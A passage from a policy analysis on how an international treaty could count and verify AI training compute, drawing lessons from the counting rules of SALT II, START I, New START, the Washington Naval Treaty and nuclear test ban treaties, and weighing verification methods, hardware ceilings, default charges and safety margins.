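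States can also influence foreign developers by setting conditions on access to their markets. The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU wherever they are based, and foreign providers generally have to appoint a representative there. If a foreign firm supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product sold in the EU, the foreign firm is still the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market, in which case the company selling the product becomes the provider.

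Treaty members could similarly refuse to let anyone sell a model without a documented compute total. That would give firms in D that want customers abroad a reason to keep records, but it would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away. A treaty should also avoid copying the EU's exclusion when counting compute, because a license that bars use in C doesn't change how much compute went into training the weights, even though it may change who is responsible for a model sold there.

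### Chips rented abroad

C's firm could train outside C by renting chips in state E and controlling the run from its own office. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The draft treaty makes each party responsible for "any entity within its jurisdiction", which could mean the state where the company is registered (C), the state where the chips are (E), or both. The two governments should have different duties. E can inspect the data center and halt the run, so it should check the model's total training compute before training starts. C can require its companies to report training they do abroad. This reporting matters most if E is outside the treaty, because C would then be the only government with any obligation.

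Remote fine-tuning is simpler. If C's firm sends training data to A's firm, which fine-tunes the model on its own servers and keeps the weights, A's government can inspect everything that matters. The European Commission similarly suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through a provider's service.

Cloud companies could help identify these runs, but they would have to ask different questions from those in earlier proposals. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer planned to train a covered model, but only when the customer used enough compute to train one. If that threshold were scaled to the example, the check would begin at about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the size of C's run. To catch C's run, the cloud company would need to ask which weights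 the customer was starting from and how much compute had already been used to train them.

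## What counting rules in arms treaties show

Inspectors who had to accept another country's figures for a model's earlier training would face a problem similar to one arms negotiators faced in the 1970s. American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile silos and bombers, but they couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried. Negotiators could either agree on a number for each kind of weapon, even if it differed from the real one, or let inspectors in to count.

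### Counting every missile of a type alike

President Carter and the Soviet leader Brezhnev signed SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, in June 1979. It limited each country to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. At most 1,320 of these could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. At most 1,200 could be launchers for these multiple-warhead missiles, and at most 820 of those launchers could be on land.

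The treaty counted missiles by type. If a country had ever flight-tested a type with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, even if some had only one. The Soviet Union had tested three of its land-based types both with one warhead and with several, so all three counted as multiple-warhead types. In two areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, launchers for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles looked alike, so the parties put all of them in the multiple-warhead category. For any launcher built or converted later, the kind had to be recognizable from the outside.

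Verifying this rule did not require inspectors. Each country relied on its own satellites and other sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other country's sensors or deliberately conceal weapons.

SALT II never entered into force. In January 1980, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records that President Reagan abandoned it in 1986, citing Soviet violations that included a second new type of intercontinental missile. The treaty allowed only one new type, and it defined a missile as new if, for example, its length, diameter or weight differed by more than 5% from those of existing types. The Soviet Union described the disputed missile as a permitted update of an older one. Counting by type had avoided arguments over the number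 of warheads but led to a dispute over what counted as a new type.

START I, signed in 1991, gave each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* limits each side to 6,000 attributed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A new type of missile counted as carrying at least the largest number of warheads it had released in a flight test. Practice releases counted too, so a country could not rehearse with ten warheads and declare three. Many new types also had a minimum based on how much weight the missile could deliver, called its throw-weight:

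**minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down**

A missile with a throw-weight of 4,100 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 200 kilograms would count as carrying at least eight warheads, even if its owner had never tested it with more than three.

A country could lower the number for some existing types, but usually by no more than four warheads per missile. If it removed more than two, it also had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back later.

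The treaty counted bombers more leniently, largely because they are too slow for a surprise attack. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, although the treaty let it carry 20. A Soviet one counted as 8 and could carry 16. These rules covered the first 150 American bombers, which could carry 3,000 missiles in total but counted as 1,500 warheads, and the first 180 Soviet bombers, which could carry 2,880 but counted as 1,440.

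START I required much more openness than SALT II. Inspectors could examine deployed missiles to confirm that none carried more warheads than the number assigned to its type. Both sides also had to broadcast the measurements from their flight tests, mostly without encryption, and hand over the recordings. The treaty took effect in 1994 and expired in December 2009.

### Counting the warheads actually deployed

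The New START Treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile. It still counted each bomber as a fixed number of warheads, now one, whatever it carried. Each side was allowed 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

Counting real warheads required more detailed declarations. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the two countries exchanged lists showing how many warheads each missile carried. Each year, inspectors could make ten short-notice visits to bases with deployed weapons, where they chose a missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as the number remained clear. Inspectors could also make eight visits a year to sites with only non-deployed weapons.

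This method would not have worked for bombers. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on them, so inspectors would have had to enter the storage bunkers to count the weapons. According to American officials cited by Kristensen (2010), the United States wanted to count the actual weapons, but Russia refused to open its bunkers.

The table shows how the three treaties would count the same weapons.

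| Weapon | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile of a type tested with ten warheads, now carrying four | One multiple-warhead launcher | 10 warheads | 4 warheads |
| American bomber equipped for 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all in storage | One bomber under the 1,320 limit | 10 warheads | 1 warhead |

Kristensen estimated that the bomber rule left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads out of the count. The United States would have counted as having 1,650 deployed warheads instead of 2,100, and Russia 1,740 instead of 2,600. Each side could therefore put more warheads on missiles and stay under the limit. Kristensen asked why, if the number counted per bomber had to be arbitrary, it should be one instead of ten, as in START I, or twelve, a typical load.

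Counting real bomber weapons had caused a different problem. Under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States counted weapons on bombers or stored at their bases, then moved many of them to central storage, where they no longer counted. A rule that counts real objects still needs a limit on where it applies, and AI developers would have the same reason to move synthetic data or rollouts to a supplier whose work didn't count.

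Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no talks on a replacement had begun by December. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised only a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks".

### A conventional number for training compute

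Attribution by type could help with a model whose training records are missing or disputed. An inspector who has the weights can count the parameters but can't see how much text the developer used. The treaty could therefore assign a standard amount of text to every model of a given size.

If negotiators followed START I's rule for missiles, they would count a model as trained on the largest number of tokens anyone was known to have used. If that were the 33 trillion DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the example model's pre-training would count as 6 × 200 billion × 33 trillion, or 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That is four times the cap and 5.5 times the real figure.

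The usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give only 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a third below the real figure. A low ratio, like the bomber rule, would reward developers for building whatever it undercounted. A model with 50 billion parameters would count as 3 × 10^23 FLOP however long its training lasted. The developer could train it on 33 trillion tokens and perform 33 times as many operations as the treaty counted.

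The high number is safer, but only as a default that a developer with good records could lower, much as a country under START I could lower the number of warheads counted for a missile by replacing its warhead platform. New START similarly counted actual warheads where inspectors could see them and used an agreed number where they couldn't. But that agreed number was far too low, and a compute cap would need one more likely to be too high.

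The comparison with missiles is limited because a missile's throw-weight restricts how many warheads it can carry, while no physical property of a model restricts how long a developer can train it. The default would have to rise whenever someone trained on more text. Missile tests also gave each side good evidence of what the other could do, because a country would hesitate to rely on ten warheads it had never tested together, and the other side could watch the tests. But a developer can train a model for much longer than anyone has before without doing anything that foreign satellites would detect.

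Attribution works better for chips, whose peak speed is fixed when they are made. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored groups of chips based on what the hardware could do, as SALT II's rule did for launchers.

### Building to the definition of a ton

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had to define the weight of a warship. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed that no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty also limited each navy's total battleship tonnage, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.

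A ship's weight changes as it takes on supplies, so the parties defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a fully crewed ship ready for sea, including ammunition and stores but not fuel or spare boiler water. Leaving out fuel let a navy with distant territories to defend build long-range ships without giving up guns or armor. A ship at the limit could weigh several thousand tons more with full tanks.

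Designers soon began shaping ships to fit the definition. Cruisers could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and the major navies began building ships close to both limits. Britain put all the main guns of its battleship *Nelson* in front of the bridge, which shortened the area that needed heavy armor and saved weight.

The United States read the treaty more generously for its aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The treaty limited them to 33,000 tons each, but another clause let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack. The United States applied this clause to the two carriers while it was still building them and left the extra weight out of their official tonnage, which in effect raised their limit by 9%.

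The same thing could happen to a compute cap with an allowance for safety training. A 9% allowance on the example cap would be 9 × 10^23 FLOP, three quarters of the compute the example developer uses to train on rollouts.

Excluding fuel did less damage than some exclusions from training compute would. More fuel took a ship further but could not replace its guns or armor. Recomputation is similar, because repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't make a model more capable. Synthetic data is different, because better training text can replace some of the training that counts. Before excluding an activity, negotiators should ask whether developers could do more of it to make up for doing less of what the treaty counts.

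The naval treaty had no inspections. Governments told each other the tonnage and main dimensions of new ships, and some of the figures were false. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers, for example, were well over 10,000 tons. But a naval attaché who knows a ship's shape and how deep it sits in the water can estimate its weight years after launch. Training compute can't be estimated in a similar way from a finished model's weights, so a false report about compute is harder to detect later than one about tonnage.

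The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

### A limit on something nobody could measure exactly

Nuclear tests resemble training runs more closely than missiles or ships do, because a test is an event and the country that carries it out keeps what it learned. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 not to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy released by 150,000 tons of TNT.

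Each country estimated the other's yields from seismic waves. The relationship is roughly:

**magnitude = a + 0.75 × log(yield)**

The constant a depends on the rock around the test. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced stronger signals than an American one of the same yield. Using a constant that was 0.3 too low would make the estimated yield about 2.5 times too high, so a lawful 150-kiloton test would look like a 377-kiloton one.

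Uncertainty like this gave the treaty's critics much to dispute. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. Michael Krepon, in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, writes that arguments over Soviet cheating kept the treaty stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* reports that both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

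The two countries eventually measured explosions together. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) describes these Joint Verification Experiments, which let nuclear experts assess ways of measuring yield. One method, which the later rules adopted, tracks the shock wave through the ground near the explosion. It is more direct than distant seismic readings, but inspectors must install equipment at the test site. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after the two leaders signed it.

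Estimates of training compute are uncertain too, and the hardware method and the formula can put the same run on opposite sides of a cap. Governments could avoid some disputes by holding a joint experiment before a treaty takes effect. Each could carry out a training run of known size on its own chips while the other's inspectors measured it by both methods. They could then agree on standard utilization figures for each type of chip. Unlike the rock under a test site, hardware and software change, so these figures would need updating.

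In 1974 the two governments also accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be violations, because scientists couldn't predict yields exactly. The same allowance would be riskier for training runs. A country whose explosion goes slightly over the limit gains only a little extra information, but a developer that goes over a compute cap still has the model and can use or copy it indefinitely. A training run also lasts weeks, so the developer can usually stop before reaching the cap, which nobody can do with an explosion. A compute treaty therefore needs this allowance less, and it could require a developer to return to an earlier saved version of the model after any overrun.

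### Peaceful explosions and groups of explosions

In the 1970s, engineers still hoped to use nuclear explosions for projects such as digging canals. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) limited each of these explosions to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapon tests. Negotiators had looked for a way to allow larger ones but, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, found none that would keep the country carrying them out from gaining information useful for weapons. The device was essentially the same whatever its purpose. AI negotiators would have the same difficulty if they allowed larger general-purpose training runs for safety or medicine.

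The two test treaties also avoided judging the purpose of each explosion. Every explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapon test, and every underground explosion elsewhere fell under the rules for peaceful ones. A limit on chip time could similarly count everything at certain data centers as capability work, whatever the developer called it. Inspectors would still have to monitor what left the other data centers, since a developer could generate training data in a center reserved for customers.

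Engineering projects often needed several explosions at nearly the same time, and distant seismic stations had more difficulty telling such explosions apart. The treaty counted two or more explosions as a group if no more than five seconds passed between one and the next and if lines of up to 40 kilometers could link all the sites. A row of ten explosions could therefore last 45 seconds, stretch 360 kilometers and still count as one group. A group's combined yield could reach 1,500 kilotons, but if it exceeded 150 kilotons, the other country had to be able to identify and measure each explosion separately.

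The checks were stricter where cheating was easier. In the 1976 version, observers measured each explosion in any group above 150 kilotons. Above 500 kilotons, they could also set up seismometers nearby to detect any undeclared explosion hidden among the others. The rules that took effect in 1990 applied at lower yields. They allowed inspections above 35 kilotons, direct measurement above 50, and local seismometers for groups above 150.

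The group rule would be dangerous to copy for split training runs, because it addressed nearly the opposite problem. The parties accepted ten explosions of 150 kilotons each, as long as none was secretly larger. A weapons designer can't learn from ten such explosions what a single explosion of 1,500 kilotons would show. But ten stages of training on the same weights produce one model trained with their combined compute. Under a similar rule, a developer could reach 10^26 FLOP by reporting ten stages of 10^25 FLOP, even if inspectors measured each stage accurately.

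The definition of a group is more useful because it depends on measurable links between events, not on anyone's intentions. Explosions were linked by time and distance, while training runs should be linked by shared weights, as under a cap on lineages. A group of explosions could extend well beyond 40 kilometers through a chain of links, just as a lineage can extend through many runs.

The treaty on peaceful explosions entered into force with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 11 December 1990. Both treaties renew every five years unless a party ends them, and there is no sign that either party has done so. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, so neither limit has had much practical effect since. That could change. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both the United States and Russia threatened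 in late 2025 to resume testing.

### Objects, events and copies

Missile and naval treaties limit how many objects a country has at one time. If the country scraps a ship or removes a warhead from a missile, its total falls. A cap on training compute counts the operations a developer has already performed, so deleting a model doesn't lower the total. Deletion is also hard to prove. Inspectors could watch workers cut up a missile launcher, but they can't know whether someone has kept a copy of a model's weights.

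Copying also makes sending a model abroad different from giving another country a warhead, because the sender's country still has the model afterward. Both copies came from the same training, so each should keep the full training compute total.

New START stopped counting a warhead once it was off its missile. This was tolerable partly because putting many warheads back takes time and the other side might notice. A developer can load a stored model onto chips within minutes, so a cap can't stop counting a model just because it is in storage.

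Explosions are events, like training runs, but they send out seismic waves that stations in other countries can record. Training sends out no comparable signal, and the chips are soon used for other work, so record-keeping should start before the run begins. As a similar precaution, START I counted a new silo as holding a missile, even if it was still empty, once workers had finished pouring the concrete or 12 months after they began digging, whichever came first.

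## How far each definition can be verified

States that sign a treaty will want to check each other's figures, which is much easier under some counting rules than others. The table builds up the example model's total step by step and lists the rules that would produce each figure.

| What counts | Total in FLOP | Compared with the cap | Rules that give this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the example model's weights | 8.4 × 10^24 | 16% under | The EU's narrow definition and the narrowest readings of SB 53 and Erben and colleagues |
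| Also generating rollouts | 1.04 × 10^25 | 4% over | A rule that counts only what the example model itself computes |
| Also running the verifier | 1.14 × 10^25 | 14% over | The likelier reading of Erben and colleagues and a middle reading of SB 53 |
| Also writing synthetic data | 1.54 × 10^25 | 54% over | The EU's cumulative definition and the broadest reading of SB 53 |
| Also training the teacher | 2.44 × 10^25 | 144% over | Casper and colleagues, and Dalrymple's rule on causal history |

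The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies its cap to each run separately, so only the 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would count toward it. Under a limit on chip time, the record would show about 17 million H100-hours but no total for the model.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy divides enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop monitored data centers from breaking the agreement, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find any existing chips that a country has hidden. The counting rule mainly affects the first task, because work at an unknown site goes uncounted under any rule. Lifland divides audits of a single company in a similar way. The auditor has to check that the visible chips did what the company claims, and that the company has no others.

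Hidden chips are the hardest of the three problems. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but has located only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest with more work, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program for recognizing data centers found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a state that tried to conceal a site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

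At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would reach the example cap in 29 days and 1,000 would reach it in about 290. A developer willing to wait could therefore break the cap with the smaller cluster, at a site that satellites would probably miss. Inference is even easier to hide, because a developer can spread it over several small sites. Generating the synthetic data over six months would take about 630 H100s at 40% utilization, or 2,500 at 10%. The steps that only a broad rule counts are thus among the easiest to hide.

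### What inspectors could see at a known site

| Step | From chip counts and power use | From logs, code and data | Only from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Thousands of linked chips running for weeks | Model size, number of tokens, saved copies of the weights | Little, if the logs are complete |
| Training on rollouts | Chips in use, but not for which part of reinforcement learning | Number of tokens trained on, saved copies of the weights | Little, if the logs are complete |
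| Generating rollouts | Activity that looks like serving customers | Number of tokens generated, samples of the text | Whether it generated more rollouts elsewhere |
| Running the verifier | A separate group of chips, if it has one | The verifier's size and the number of tokens it read | Whether it checked more rollouts elsewhere |
| Writing synthetic data | Activity that looks like serving customers | The teacher's size and output, if it ran on monitored chips | The origin of purchased text, and how much the seller discarded |
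| Training the teacher | Nothing, if it happened before monitoring began | Records of the earlier run, if they exist | Nearly everything, for an old or foreign teacher |

Inspectors can check pre-training most thoroughly. If the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and records the order of the training data, an inspector can pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and compare the result with the later copy. Repeating 1% of the example model's pre-training would take 10,000 H100s about five hours. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work.

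Rerunning the declared training can confirm that it took place, but not that the developer declared everything. An inspector could repeat every step of the example model's pre-training without learning that a teacher model had generated a sixth of the text.

An inspector can check generated text by regenerating a sample of the chips' output with the declared model. The match is never perfect, because small differences in how chips calculate can change the output. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on LessWrong, warns that current prototypes tolerate a 1% error, so an undeclared model could write 1% of a server's output without raising suspicion. A commenter objected that the 1% applies to the tokens within each answer, and that an answer from a different model would have far more mismatches, so inspectors could catch it by checking whole answers. Even if the post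 is right, the example developer would have to produce 500 trillion tokens of declared text to hide its 5 trillion tokens of rollouts.

The company logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record how many tokens each job processed, but would include the text only if the customer allowed the company to keep it. A developer could therefore disguise its own rollouts as work for a customer who had not given permission.

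Some evidence has to come from people. An employee may know that a teacher model generated part of the training text even if no instrument recorded it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside a laboratory's staff, question them and examine the hardware. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk-assessment teams have. A government might be less willing to give a rival country's inspectors the same access.

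Many of the technical tools for verification are unfinished. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that governments pausing training now would have to switch data centers off and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data center and funding research on verification.

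### How large the errors are

Erben and colleagues found that the hardware method and the formula differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a spread of 0.68. Earlier work found differences of up to a factor of 2. The table applies these margins, and the European Commission's 30%, to the example model's totals. Figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so any figure above 1 exceeds the cap.

| Calculated total | Within 30% | Within a factor of 1.4 | Within a factor of 2 |
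|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.59 to 1.09 | 0.60 to 1.18 | 0.42 to 1.68 |
| 1.04 | 0.73 to 1.35 | 0.74 to 1.46 | 0.52 to 2.08 |
| 1.14 | 0.80 to 1.48 | 0.81 to 1.60 | 0.57 to 2.28 |
| 1.54 | 1.08 to 2.00 | 1.10 to 2.16 | 0.77 to 3.08 |
| 2.44 | 1.71 to 3.17 | 1.74 to 3.42 | 1.22 to 4.88 |

With a measurement error of 30% or a factor of 1.4, an inspector couldn't be sure whether the three lowest totals were within the cap. With an error of a factor of 2, only the highest total would clearly exceed it. For this model, the choice of counting rule matters more than measurement error, since the highest total is 2.9 times the lowest.

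Counting more steps doesn't necessarily make the total less accurate. If the figure for each of the six steps had an independent error of about 30%, the errors would partly cancel, and the broadest total would typically be off by about 15%. The narrowest total would be off by about 26%, because pre-training dominates it. But if the developer assumed the same wrong utilization for every step, the errors wouldn't be independent and would cancel less.

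The two methods can also give the same false figure. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them wouldn't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the information for both. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation, a threshold far too loose for a cap. They also suggest a third estimate based on energy use. Pre-training the example model on 10,000 H100s would take about 5 gigawatt-hours, which the electricity company could confirm independently. But energy use wouldn't show which model the chips were training, or how efficiently.

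Dean and Larsen are more optimistic about audits of chip time. They say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That figure is a forecast based on their analysis of how a company might mislead auditors and how well stronger auditing would work, not a result from real audits. They worry most about cheating by using chips outside the company and by misclassifying capability work, both of which can happen without deliberate lying. In a post accompanying the proposal, they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

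Even a 6% error would be too large for enforcing a cap on individual models. If a company with 100,000 H100s concealed 6% of its chip time for a year, it could perform 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at 40% utilization, more than seven times the example cap.

Outsiders without access to a company's records must rely on rougher estimates. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Anthropic said only that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders can't tell how far off the estimates were, and they can't check Anthropic's statement either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms.

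The overestimates are a reason not to infer compute from a model's performance, which Erben and colleagues suggest as another check. Estimating compute from loss would also miss reinforcement learning and other later training. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

### Broad rules need records, narrow rules need boundaries

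Under the broadest rule, two thirds of the example model's total (1.6 × 10^25 FLOP) comes from steps that don't change its weights, and inspectors depend heavily on the developer's records for these steps. A developer that hides the teacher model can leave 9 × 10^24 FLOP out of its reported total, and an inspector who has only the finished model can't prove the omission.

The narrowest rule avoids this problem by not counting those steps, so the developer can legally do as much of that work as it likes. But inspectors would still have to check that the excluded work was what the developer said it was. A group of chips reported as generating synthetic data might be doing extra pre-training, and inspectors can't distinguish the two using hardware measurements. Under either rule, inspectors need access to inference as well as training.

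The easiest total to verify is the most computation that a known group of chips could have performed. Erben and colleagues note that cloud companies' records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, but an upper limit may be enough under a cap. If a developer had 1,000 H100s for three months, the chips could have performed at most about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 60% utilization. An inspector could conclude that these chips alone hadn't reached the example cap without knowing what they were used for. The developer would still have to document any weights or data it brought in from elsewhere.

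### A broad duty with a hardware ceiling

A treaty could require developers to count all compute, including the teacher model's, and also limit chip-hours, which inspectors can check directly. The draft treaty and other proposals already combine caps on training compute with limits on hardware. The counting requirement would let officials punish a developer if a whistleblower later revealed an undeclared teacher, and the chip-hour limit would restrict how far a developer could exceed the cap before anyone found out.

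Suppose the treaty allows 13.9 million H100-hours for each model. That is enough to perform 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilization, so even an inefficient developer could use all the compute permitted by the 10^25 FLOP cap. All six steps for the example model take about 17 million hours at 40% utilization, so the project would exceed the ceiling on hours. At 60% utilization, they would take only 11.3 million hours and stay under the ceiling, even though they use almost two and a half times as many FLOP as the cap permits. The ceiling would allow up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP at that utilization.

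A ceiling of 4.6 million hours would prevent anyone with 60% utilization or less from exceeding the cap. But a developer with 20% utilization could perform only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of what the treaty is meant to allow. A looser ceiling seems better, as long as inspectors also check the developer's records.

Inspectors would also need to know which chips a developer used for each model. A company with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, enough for 63 projects at the looser ceiling. The treaty could require the developer to make each large model in a separate part of a data center, with limited network connections to the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten include such bandwidth limits in their taxonomy.

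Even with separation, the developer could train the teacher and write the synthetic data in another part of the data center. The work left for the example model would then take about 7.9 million hours at 40% utilization, well under the looser ceiling. Inspectors would have to check the source of any incoming data, so a hardware ceiling reduces the need for records but doesn't remove it.

### Default charges for missing records

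When records are missing, the treaty could set a high default figure, as START I did for some new types of missile. Suppose the developer admits that a trillion of its tokens are synthetic but provides no logs of how it made them. Inspectors might assume a teacher with a trillion active parameters that wrote ten tokens for every one the developer used. That would add 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the example model's total, five times the real 4 × 10^24, so the developer would have a strong reason to provide the logs.

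But the default has to be higher than almost any real figure. If the example teacher had generated a hundred tokens for every one the developer used, the correct count would be 10^26 FLOP, and the developer could lower its count by 8 × 10^25 FLOP by losing its logs. The treaty could prevent this by making it an offense to destroy logs or fail to keep them, and by treating the default as a minimum if other evidence pointed to a higher figure.

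Inspectors also have to know that something is missing before they can apply the default. A developer that passed off the trillion tokens as human writing would avoid it, and Erben and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text and which model wrote it. The treaty could apply the default to all text of unknown origin, but then a developer using ordinary web pages could be counted as exceeding the cap when its actual compute was below it. Defaults work better for sources that inspectors can identify, such as a purchased dataset or a set of downloaded weights.

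### A margin below the cap

A safety margin allows for honest measurement error. If the true total could be 1.3 times the reported one, a developer would have to report no more than 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP to be sure of staying within the example cap. The limit would be 7.1 × 10^24 if the true total could be 1.4 times the reported one, and 5 × 10^24 if it could be twice as high. The example model would exceed all three limits, even if only updates to its weights counted.

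The treaty could set the margin according to the quality of the evidence, because a fixed margin would penalize developers that measure accurately. A developer whose hardware and formula estimates agreed, and whose logs inspectors had confirmed by rerunning parts of the training, might need a margin for an error of only 10%. It could then report up to 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP more than the 30% margin would allow, a difference slightly larger than the compute the example developer uses to train on rollouts.

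No reasonable margin would make up for a large omission. If the developer left out the teacher's training and the synthetic data, its reported total would be too low by 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the entire cap.

If the treaty used a broad count with the 10% margin, the developer of the example model would have to change its plans. It could replace the synthetic data with ordinary text and do without the teacher, which would bring the total down to 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would still have to cut the remaining work by about a fifth.
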